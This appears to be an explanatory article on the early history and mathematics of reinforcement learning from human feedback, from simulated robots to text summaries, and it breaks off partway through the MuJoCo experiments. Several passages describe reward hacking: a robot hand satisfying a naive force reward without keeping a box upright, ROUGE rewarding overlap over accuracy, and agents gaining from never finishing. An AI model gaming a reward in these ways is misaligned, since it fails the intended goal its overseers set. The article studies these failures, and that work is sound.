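# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: the first experiments, from simulated robots to text summaries

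## Goals that people can judge but not write down

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of what it does. People compare two behaviours, or two pieces of text, and pick the better one. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to produce whatever that network scores highly. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in experiments, first on simulated robots and Atari games and then on written text. Companies later used it to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT.

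### Reinforcement learning and its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, acts in an environment. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives a probability to each action it could take next. A trajectory is a sequence of observations and actions. Training adjusts the policy, usually a little at a time, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

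The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected total reward of the policy $\pi$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $r$ is the reward function, which turns a state and an action into a number. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The expectation averages over the randomness in the policy's choices and in the environment.

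Mountain Car, a standard test problem, shows how these parts work together. A car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to gain momentum. The state is the car's position and speed, and the action is a push forwards or backwards. The usual reward is −1 for every time step until the car reaches the top, so the policy that gets there soonest has the highest total. The agent learns to rock without being told to, because reaching the top sooner means fewer −1s.

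Somebody has to supply the reward function $r$, because this procedure doesn't produce it. In Mountain Car, one line of code is enough. Atari games have a built-in score, and the rules of chess determine who won. The big successes of reinforcement learning in the mid-2010s came from problems like these, where a good reward function was already available.

### When the reward is hard to write

Most jobs that people want done have no score attached. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward function must turn sensor readings, such as camera pixels and joint angles, into a number for how well the cooking is going. A programmer might start by rewarding warm, yellow, lumpy contents in the pan, then add penalties for bits of shell, egg on the floor, burnt egg, and a burner left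 on after the robot has walked away. If the programmer forgets to penalize a mistake, training can produce a robot that makes it for a slightly higher score. Yet almost anyone could watch two short videos of the robot and tell which attempt went better.

Even with a complete list of what matters, someone must still decide how much weight to give each item. In 2009, Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng framed the planning of cancer treatment as a reinforcement learning problem and gave a patient's death a reward of −60. Medical knowledge does not determine that number, or how much tumour shrinkage should offset it.

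Summarising text is a different sort of case, because there researchers did have a formula. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary, meaning one that a person wrote for the same document. In its basic form it is a fraction:

$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences in the reference that also occur in the summary}}{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences in the reference}}$$

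ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

Suppose the reference summary reads "The council rejected the plan to close the library". The summary "The council approved the plan to close the library" reverses the meaning, yet it matches eight of the nine words and six of the eight word pairs, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.89 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.75. "Councillors voted to keep the library open" is accurate but scores only 0.33 and 0.13. Averaged over many documents, the measure can still help to rank systems, since poor summaries tend to share fewer words with the reference. Using it as a reward is riskier, because training would then push the system to increase overlap, whether or not accuracy also improved.

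Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the given reward but fails the intended goal. In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues recorded a mild case on a real robot. A five-fingered hand on a mechanical arm had to pick up a small cardboard box and keep it the right way round. It had no camera, only estimates of the force at each fingertip. As a comparison for their own method, the researchers wrote a simple reward by hand that aimed for a certain total force across the fingers. The robot learned to lift the box fairly reliably, in ten of fifteen grasps at the end of the worst trial, but it did not keep the box in its original orientation. A tilted box can press on the fingers as hard as a level one. When the researchers instead fitted a reward function to a person's ratings, using the same force readings, the robot learned successful grasps in all three trials,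 so the sensors were not the whole problem. The researchers call their hand-written function naive, and a more patient engineer might have found a better one, but it fell short even with a single box and a single hand, in a task that roboticists had studied for decades.

### Demonstrations, and a person as the reward

One way around the problem is to show the agent what to do. In imitation learning, a person performs the task, a program records which action the person took in each situation, and the policy learns to predict those actions. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to find a reward function under which the person's behaviour would have been optimal, and then trains an agent on that function. Many reward functions fit the recordings. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. The algorithms therefore need an extra condition,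 such as requiring the demonstrator's actions to beat the alternatives by some margin.

Both methods need someone who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues point to robots with many joints and bodies unlike ours, which a person has no natural way to steer. Daniel and colleagues mention fast movements, such as throwing a basketball, which the demonstrator may first have to master. Swarms are harder still. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to train large groups of small robots, where the person knows what the group should achieve but not what any single robot should do. In all these cases people can still recognise a good result.

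In principle, a person could supply the reward directly by watching the agent and typing in $r$ at every step, and the mathematics above would not change. But Christiano and colleagues estimated that modern systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. At forty hours a week, one person would take 25 weeks to watch a thousand hours of play, and this would train only one agent for one game. They thought the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude.

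Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and trained a neural network, called the reward model, on those judgements. The reward model estimates how people would judge the behaviour they never see, and the agent trains on its scores. They wanted a method with four properties: it should work where people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, allow non-experts to teach the agent, scale to large problems, and take little of people's time. Learning a reward from human judgements was already a fairly old idea, and earlier projects had met some of these conditions, but none had met all four.

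### Attempts before 2017

The method closest to ordinary animal training was TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people watch a screen and press one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent fitted a linear model to the key presses to predict how much approval each action would earn in each situation, then took the action with the highest prediction. It did no planning, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already thought about long-term consequences before pressing a key. In the Mountain Car task, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge a particular action, so each key press counted towards everything the agent had done between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

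Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained them on Mountain Car. At least a quarter of each group could not program. Knox and Stone told the trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of training. The Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game, when other learning methods had barely started. But most trainers gave up by the fifth game, saying they could not get the agent to play any better. The best automatic method in the comparison went on to clear over 500,000 lines after 3,000 games.

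Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag instead had a robot run a whole policy from start to finish and asked an expert to rank the run against earlier ones. The program learned a utility function from the rankings, a weighted sum that scored entire runs, and an evolutionary search used it to propose the next policy. In one test, a simulated robot with eight infra-red sensors and two motors had to reach a goal in a maze. It succeeded after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the search relied on the expert's rankings alone. The method needed a good description of each run. When the researchers tried to learn the utility from the 121 weights of the robot's neural network, they made almost no progress, because a small change in a weight can change the behaviour completely. They succeeded when they grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each run by the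 share of time it spent in each cluster.

A year later Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, cut the number of rankings further. APRIL stands for "Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning", where "active" means that the program chooses what to show the expert. It considers the utility functions that fit the expert's answers so far, then picks the new policy that maximises the expected utility of the better of two runs, the new one and the best so far. The expert says only whether the new run is better. On Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment with two state variables, tumour size and toxicity, APRIL needed about fifteen rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning. The comparison also shows how useful a demonstration can be, since inverse reinforcement learning, given an expert's trajectory to start from, solved the cancer task by its second round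 and Mountain Car in seven rounds on average.

Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues had already used the cancer task in work from 2011, which Fürnkranz and others extended in 2012. Their method ranked the actions available to an agent in each state instead of ranking whole policies. The agent tried each action in simulation, followed its current policy to the end, and compared the outcomes. The problem was tiny, with four possible drug doses and a horizon of six months, and no person took part. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli pointed out in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012) that the method derived its preferences from the reward function, which had to be known.

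Wilson and colleagues showed their expert two short runs from the same starting state and asked which was more like the desired behaviour. The expert was a program with a hand-designed target policy. Each run lasted ten steps in Mountain Car and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in a bicycle-balancing task. The learner kept a probability distribution over the parameters of the expert's ideal policy, rather than learning a reward function. It updated the distribution after each answer and took the most probable policy. It could handle policies with 12 to 100 parameters on four textbook control problems. Selecting the queries carefully sometimes greatly reduced the number needed. In Mountain Car, 50 selected queries worked as well as more than 500 random ones. The method needed a simulator that could start from any state.

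Daniel and colleagues, whose robot hand appeared above, objected to comparisons. They argued that a comparison carries one bit, while psychological experiments suggest that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when they judge a stimulus along one dimension. They asked instead for numerical ratings in the range of ±1,000, and fitted a statistical model that allowed for noise in the ratings and estimated its own uncertainty. A person rated a grasp only when the model's uncertainty was high. In three trials of 150 grasps each, the person rated 6, 12 and 27 grasps. The third trial needed more ratings because a thumb joint broke and the robot had to find a new grip. The researchers then used the learned reward to train the hand to pick up a wooden pestle, with no further ratings. Christiano and colleagues later went back to comparisons because they found them easier for people to give in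 some domains and just as useful for learning what people preferred.

### What held the early work back

These programs all had little to learn from. A few dozen answers can set the weights in a simple formula, but they cannot also teach a program what to look for in a camera image. So the researchers supplied a compact description of the behaviour: board features in Tetris, fingertip forces for the hand, and powers of position and speed for Wilson's car. The 2012 paper from Akrour's group got its features by automatically clustering sensor data, so Christiano and colleagues are not quite right, in this case, to say that the group relied on hand-coded features. But the paper's utility function was still a plain weighted sum, and its test tasks had two state variables. The robots in the 2017 experiments had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari agents got no hand-made features.

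When people judged whole runs, each answer took a lot of their time and didn't show which part of the run was better. Akrour and colleagues suggested in both papers that an expert may like or dislike only a fragment of a run. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds, and the average answer took three to five seconds. They estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time. The extra data is a large part of why they could use a neural network as the reward model.

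Real people gave the feedback in TAMER and in the experiments on the robot hand. In the 2011 and 2012 papers by Akrour's group and in Wilson's, a program stood in for the expert, preferring for instance whichever run ended with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity. Using a program makes an experiment repeatable, but it leaves out much of the problem. A goal that can be written into such a program could have served as the reward in the first place, and a program does not get bored or change its standards halfway through. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) later used a human expert and a small physical robot. But by 2017 nobody had shown that ordinary people's judgements could train a large neural network on a hard task.

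### Language models as policies

From 2019 the experiments replace the robot with a language model. This is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

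The model generates text by drawing a token from its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, uses a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, to adjust the network's parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. No one has to label the text. Fine-tuning continues from those parameters on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, such as articles paired with summaries that people wrote. In the terms used above, the model is a policy, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action.

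Fine-tuning on human summaries is therefore imitation learning, and it has the same weaknesses. The training objective depends only on the probability of each token in the reference, so a wrong name may be penalized no more than an unexpected synonym. It also trains the model to copy careless examples along with good ones. A person comparing summaries only has to read two and choose one, which is easier than writing a good summary. OpenAI was not the only group to try this on text. *APRIL* (2018), which happens to share its name with the robotics work, learned a ranking of candidate summaries from preferences and then used reinforcement learning to produce summaries that rank highly. This was partly to get more use out of each preference, since an earlier technique had used each one for a single update and then discarded it.

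The main experiments came in this order:

- **June 2017:** OpenAI and DeepMind train simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons of short clips, and teach one robot a backflip for which nobody had written a reward.
- **November 2018:** researchers at the same two companies combine comparisons with demonstrations in Atari games.
- **September 2019:** OpenAI fine-tunes a language model on comparisons, to continue text in a chosen style and to write summaries.
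- **September 2020:** OpenAI trains larger models to summarise posts from the website Reddit.
- **September 2021:** OpenAI extends the method to whole books, building each summary out of summaries of the parts.

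## How comparisons become a reward function

Reinforcement learning needs a number at every step, but a comparison only records which of two clips a person picked. All the experiments get these numbers by fitting a reward model to the choices, on the assumption that the person has some hidden reward in mind and usually picks the clip with more of it. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

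### From two clips to a probability

Take two clips, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, of the same length. The reward model $\hat r$ gives a number to each step, based on the observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$. Adding up the steps gives a total for each clip:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \hat r(o_t, a_t)$$

The difference between the totals gives the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

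$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

The last expression is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal totals give 0.5. The sum has no discount factor, so Christiano and colleagues in effect assume the labeller does not care when something good happens within the clip.

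Training minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and the labels:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \Big( m \log p + (1 - m) \log (1 - p) \Big)$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons collected, and $p$ is the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first clip. The label $m$ is 1 if the labeller chose the first clip, 0 if the labeller chose the second, and one half if the labeller called them equally good. In 2017, labellers could also say they were unable to compare the clips, and the researchers left those pairs out.

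Suppose the reward model gives two clips totals of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that the labeller picks the first clip is 0.731. If the labeller does, the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313. If the labeller picks the second, the loss is 1.313. An uninformed prediction of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.693 either way. Training then adjusts the network to raise the total of the chosen clip and lower the other. The strength of this adjustment is one minus the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so a surprising choice changes the model more (0.731 for the second clip, compared with 0.269 for the first).

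This becomes a problem when the surprise is a slip of the finger. At a gap of 8, the formula expects a contrary answer about once in 3,000 comparisons, and one such answer costs as much as 25 expected answers at a gap of 1. But people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time:

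$$\hat P' = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

| Gap between totals | Random answers assumed | Probability of the expected answer | Loss if the labeller gives it | Loss if the labeller gives the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.708 | 0.345 | 1.231 |
| 8 | none | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.950 | 0.052 | 3.0 |

With the assumption, no single answer can add more than about 3.0 to the loss. When a label contradicts a predicted reward gap of 8, its gradient also falls from almost 1 to 0.006, so the label has almost no effect on training. The assumption makes little difference for close pairs.

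### Chess ratings and choices among several

The formula comes from a method for ranking items from paired comparisons, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that it beats another is its share of their combined strength. Writing the strength as $e$ raised to a score gives the formula above. Arpad Elo's chess ratings use the same idea. In the usual version, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a reward gap of 1.0 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

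The psychologists Roger Shepard and Duncan Luce, writing in the late 1950s, had a rule for choices among any number of options. With scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the probability of choosing option $i$ is:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. OpenAI used this version in 2019, when labellers picked the best of four texts. If one text scores 1.2 and the other three score 0.2, the first is chosen with probability 0.475. It is still 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as any one of the others, as in the two-way example, because under Luce's rule the odds between two options don't depend on the other options. That assumption is doubtful when two summaries are almost identical, since they will mostly take votes from each other.

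### What comparisons leave undetermined

If every step in two clips of equal length earns an extra 5 points, both totals rise by the same amount and the difference between them doesn't change. So comparing such clips cannot show where the reward's zero point is. This is harmless in a task that runs for a fixed time, because every policy gains the same bonus. In a task that can end early, it may reverse the goal. In Mountain Car, adding 2 to every step would turn the usual −1 into +1, and the best policy would then be to stay in the valley forever. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents in small grid worlds did catastrophically badly until the researchers patched this problem. The 2017 experiments avoided it because Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings, for the separate reason that an ending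 can reveal what the task is.

More varied comparisons would remove this ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. If people could compare stretches of any length, including an empty one, and answered exactly as the logistic formula predicts, their answers would determine the reward of every step that can occur. The empty stretch supplies the missing reference point because it earns zero by definition, but labellers in the experiments were never asked to compare a clip with an empty one.

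Doubling all the rewards in the example above raises the predicted probability that a labeller chooses the first clip from 0.731 to 0.881. Comparing these predictions with how often labellers actually choose it shows which scale fits better. The fitted scale therefore reflects how consistent the labellers are, which may not match how much the difference matters to them. If they never contradict each other, a larger scale always fits slightly better, and only a separate penalty on large parameters stops it from growing.

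Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy answers can carry more information than perfect ones. An example from Knox and colleagues shows why. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. But a person who never errs prefers the prize to safety and safety to the loss whether the prize is 9 or 11, so perfect comparisons of these outcomes cannot settle what the agent should do. With logistic noise, the size of the prize affects how often the person makes mistakes, but those mistakes are rare. The person would choose safety over the prize about once in 8,000 comparisons if the prize is 9, and once in 60,000 if it is 11. Unless there are outcomes in between to compare, no realistic dataset could separate the two, and a 10% rate of random answers would hide the difference. Skalse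 and colleagues themselves warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

Text adds one more freedom. A labeller compares two summaries $y_1$ and $y_2$ of the same post $x$, and never a summary of one post with a summary of another. Any offset $b(x)$ that depends only on the post cancels:

$$\big[r(x, y_1) + b(x)\big] - \big[r(x, y_2) + b(x)\big] = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

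A score of 3 for a summary of one post and 1 for a summary of another is therefore no evidence that the first summary is better. The offset doesn't change which summary is best for a given post, but it adds noise to training, because the policy may seem to have done well when it was only given a post with a high offset.

Reinforcement learning algorithms have settings that work only for rewards of roughly the expected size, so researchers fix by convention what the comparisons leave open. In 2017 they shifted and scaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. They also averaged several reward models, normalising each one first because each could have its own zero and scale. Normalising also matters for text because the policy's reward includes a deduction for drifting away from the starting model, and the scale of the learned reward determines how much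 that deduction counts. The 2019 experiments set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 on texts from the starting model. The 2020 experiment shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. A single shift for the whole dataset doesn't remove the offsets for individual posts, but the learning algorithm can subtract its own estimate of the average reward for each post.

### Why ask for comparisons at all

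Scores would remove some of these problems, since a rating of 7 out of 10 at least has a zero and a unit. Christiano and colleagues said they preferred comparisons mainly because people make them more consistently, especially on the robot tasks. Someone who gives a stumbling robot a 6 in the first minute may not have enough room left on the scale for a good runner an hour later, but can still say that the runner is better. Training the network to predict comparisons also worked much better in the researchers' tests on the robot tasks, where true rewards vary so widely in size that they are hard to predict directly.

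A comparison carries at most one bit, a drawback that Daniel's group pointed out in 2014. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, show how this can mislead a reward model even when every label is right. Suppose a person wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough for toys, and every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one. A reward model that has learned "red is good" fits the data perfectly, but it favours the wrong box when the small one is red and the large one is blue. More comparisons would help only if some of them broke the link between size and colour. The researchers instead collect a short reason with each label, such as "it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the network represents clips, and the training loss makes the preference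 depend on that direction more than on anything else. In tests with the colours swapped and on new tasks, this improved the reward model's accuracy by up to 1.5 times.

### The sum of rewards, or the quality of the decisions

The formula assumes that a person judges a clip only by what happens in it and ignores where it leads. Knox, who had built TAMER with Stone, and his co-authors on the 2022 paper think this is wrong. They give the example of two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is already about to hit the wall but only scrapes it. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

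Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available. Where actions have predictable results, this is:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

$V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent could still collect from state $s$. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −100 and a scrape gives −1. The first car could have braked, so its clip starts at a value of 0 and ends at −100, a regret of 100. A scrape was already the best possible outcome when the second car's clip began, so its regret is zero. Regret replaces summed reward in the logistic formula, with the sign reversed because lower regret is better.

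To test this, the researchers taught people on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After dropping those who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Guessing gives an average loss of 0.69, which means a typical probability of 0.50 for the person's actual answer. Summed reward lowered the loss to 0.62 (a probability of 0.54), and regret lowered it to 0.57 (also a probability of 0.57). Regret fits better, but neither formula predicts people very well. When the researchers trained agents on the answers, both formulas led to near-optimal driving if there was enough data, and regret did so more often with little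 data. Regret also makes the demanding assumption that people can recognise the best move when they see it.

If people judge by regret but the program fits sums of reward, the 2017 method learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one, and treats that number as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. The mistake often does little harm. The best action in any state scores zero and every other action scores less, so an agent that maximises the total still picks the best action each time. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on this when it notes that the old method still leads to an equivalent optimal policy. The free constant is a danger here too, because a small positive error at every step would reward an agent for never finishing. The learned numbers also depend on the setting.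 For example, how bad it is to drive towards a wall depends on the brakes.

The dispute does affect how to read experiments with a synthetic oracle, a program that answers from the true reward. The oracle in the 2017 paper compares sums of reward, so those runs test the method under conditions where its main assumption holds exactly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids simulating labels this way because such labels do not match human judgements. It compares whole trajectories instead, although this makes it harder to work out which steps deserve the credit.

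Other researchers have looked for something between the two formulas. Marklund and Van Roy, in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), add the reward a person expects after the clip to the reward within it, and show that a program can recover the person's goals even when those expectations are wrong. *SP3O* (2026) also counts the value of where a clip ends, but assumes less knowledge of the environment than regret does. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), point out that what happens after a clip depends on the agent's abilities. For example, a short road along a cliff is the better choice for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a learner that sometimes swerves. In their human study, people's preferences changed when their beliefs about the agent's abilities were changed. Their simulations suggest that it is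 often harmful for labellers to assume the agent will act perfectly later on.

Researchers can also influence the labellers instead of changing the formula. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) found that people followed either formula closely when the screen showed them the relevant number, or when they had practised judging that way. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. The practice did not always carry over to a new task, perhaps because applying a rule there was tiring.

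Most of this dispute doesn't affect the text experiments, because two summaries of one post have the same starting point and nothing follows either of them. Regret and summed reward therefore give the same probabilities. The dispute does matter when a language model works through many steps. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by where they expect it to lead, which a sum of the rewards so far leaves out.

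### When labellers disagree

A predicted probability of 0.731 can mean that every labeller usually chooses the first clip but sometimes chooses the second, or that 73% of labellers always choose the first and 27% never do. The loss is the same in both cases, so the reward model learns the same gap of 1.0.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the fit does with such mixtures. If labellers compare all pairs of options equally often, the learned scores rank the options by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. Here it is the average probability that an option beats another one:

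$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{b} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

The fitted reward reflects how many people prefer something, but not how strongly. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families who would rather not read about grants for poor students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain 10. The average benefit is +1.2, but because only one user in five prefers to see the information, including it scores 1.4 lower than leaving it out, and training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. If the disagreement is only noise of the same kind for every option, the ranking matches the average benefit. In general, though, they prove that no method can recover the average from comparisons alone. They add that labellers who understand the system may have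 a reason to lie, as voters do under a Borda count.

They also tested the effect on a public dataset in which labellers chose the more helpful chatbot answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward model's input did not include which criterion the labeller had used. They then tested it on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. The model scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time when trained only on the harmlessness comparisons, 52% when trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, and 25% when trained on both. A model that instead learned a range of possible scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of the range, reduced this to 13% but was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness.

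Some preferences fit no set of scores. For example, someone might compare three robot gaits on position, speed and stability, and prefer whichever wins on two of the three. Gait A can then beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. The logistic formula fits these preferences best by giving all three gaits the same score, so it predicts 0.5 for every pair even though this person always makes the same choice. Pooling comparisons from several labellers can produce the same kind of cycle even when each labeller is consistent. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) drop the score and look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. They prove that finding one exactly takes polynomial time, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, which removes one practical argument for reducing preferences to a single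 score.

### From whole clips to single steps

In the 2017 method, the labeller judges a whole clip, but the agent receives a predicted reward at each step. Many different sets of step rewards fit the same label. A five-step clip with a total reward of 1.2 could have 0.24 at each step, or 1.2 at the step where the robot lands its jump and 0 at the others. Training on one comparison doesn't distinguish between these, because it raises the predicted reward for every step of the preferred clip by the same amount, including the clumsy steps.

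The network can separate good steps from bad because similar steps appear in many clips. If landings appear mostly in preferred clips and stumbles mostly in rejected ones, it can learn to tell them apart. This requires many varied comparisons and is harder with longer clips. Christiano and colleagues found that the model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that this mismatch is a central weakness of the approach. A network that has learned to rank whole clips can be quite unreliable when it scores single steps, and the policy then trains on those scores. Their method instead scores each recorded clip as a whole and trains the policy to imitate all the actions in it, with a weight that grows exponentially with the clip's score. On simulated robot tasks it did consistently better than existing methods.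 The labels came from a program with access to expert measures such as the true reward, so the result does not show how well the method works when people make labeling errors. The method also does not identify which actions deserved the credit, so a poor move in a good clip gets the same weight as the rest. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people instead provide more information by also labeling why they preferred a clip.

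In the text experiments, the reward model scores finished summaries, the same kind of object it was trained on. The policy receives this score once, after the last token, so the reinforcement learning algorithm has to determine which words contributed to it.

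## Simulated robots trained from a few hundred comparisons

Christiano and colleagues first trained simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Eight of the tasks were standard ones that already had reward functions. The researchers hid these functions from the agent, trained it on comparisons instead, and used the functions afterwards to score the results. They then taught two of the robots movements that had no reward function.

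### Three processes at once

The method runs three processes side by side:

1. The policy moves the robot and learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's current scores as its reward.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips from this experience and sends them to a person to compare.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons so far and passes its new parameters back to the first process.

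The robots learned with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues had published in 2015. TRPO collects a batch of experience and estimates the advantage $\hat A$ of each action, meaning how much more reward followed it than the policy usually gets from that state. It then makes high-advantage actions more likely, within a limit on how far the policy may move in one update:

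$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,\hat A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] \le \epsilon$$

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\epsilon$ is the limit.

Christiano and colleagues chose this kind of algorithm because their reward kept changing. TRPO learns only from new experience, scored by the latest reward model. But it can explore too little when the reward changes, because a policy that has settled on one way of moving may not try another. The researchers therefore increased a bonus for varied actions and left every other setting at values known to work for ordinary reinforcement learning.

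The reward model consisted of three small networks, each with two layers of 64 units. Each network trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. The agent's reward was the average of the three networks' outputs. For each network, the researchers set aside about 37% of the data as a check. They adjusted a penalty on large parameters to keep the loss on this held-out data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training data. A much higher ratio would have meant the network was memorising its comparisons.

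The program also used the three copies to choose which pairs of clips to show the labeller. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each copy predict the labeller's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Suppose the copies give the first clip in a pair probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of being chosen. That pair goes to the labeller ahead of one where all three give 0.5. The average is the same, but at least one copy must be badly wrong about the first pair, while all three predict that the clips in the second are about equally good.

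A quarter of the comparisons came at the very start, from a robot moving at random. After $T$ steps of training, the rate of new ones was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

so it fell to half after two million steps and a quarter after six million. The early comparisons gave the agent a usable reward to start from, and the later ones covered behaviour that it had only just learned.

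### Keeping the goal out of the simulator

In the standard version of several tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over. This reveals part of the goal, since an agent that usually earns positive rewards will learn to stay upright to keep earning them. Christiano and colleagues instead let the episodes continue after a fall and added a penalty for falling to the hidden reward. The agent had to learn about the penalty from the comparisons.

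The researchers also removed the standard tasks' penalty on large torques, the turning forces at the joints, because nobody can see torque in a video. This made the test fairer to the labellers, but it also removed a part of the goal that the robots could not have learned from comparisons of video clips.

The contractors who labelled most of the tasks did not know the robots or the algorithm. They got a short rule for each task:

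| Task | What labellers should prefer |
|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | Body moving right; if tied, body higher up |
| Walker (two legs) | The same |
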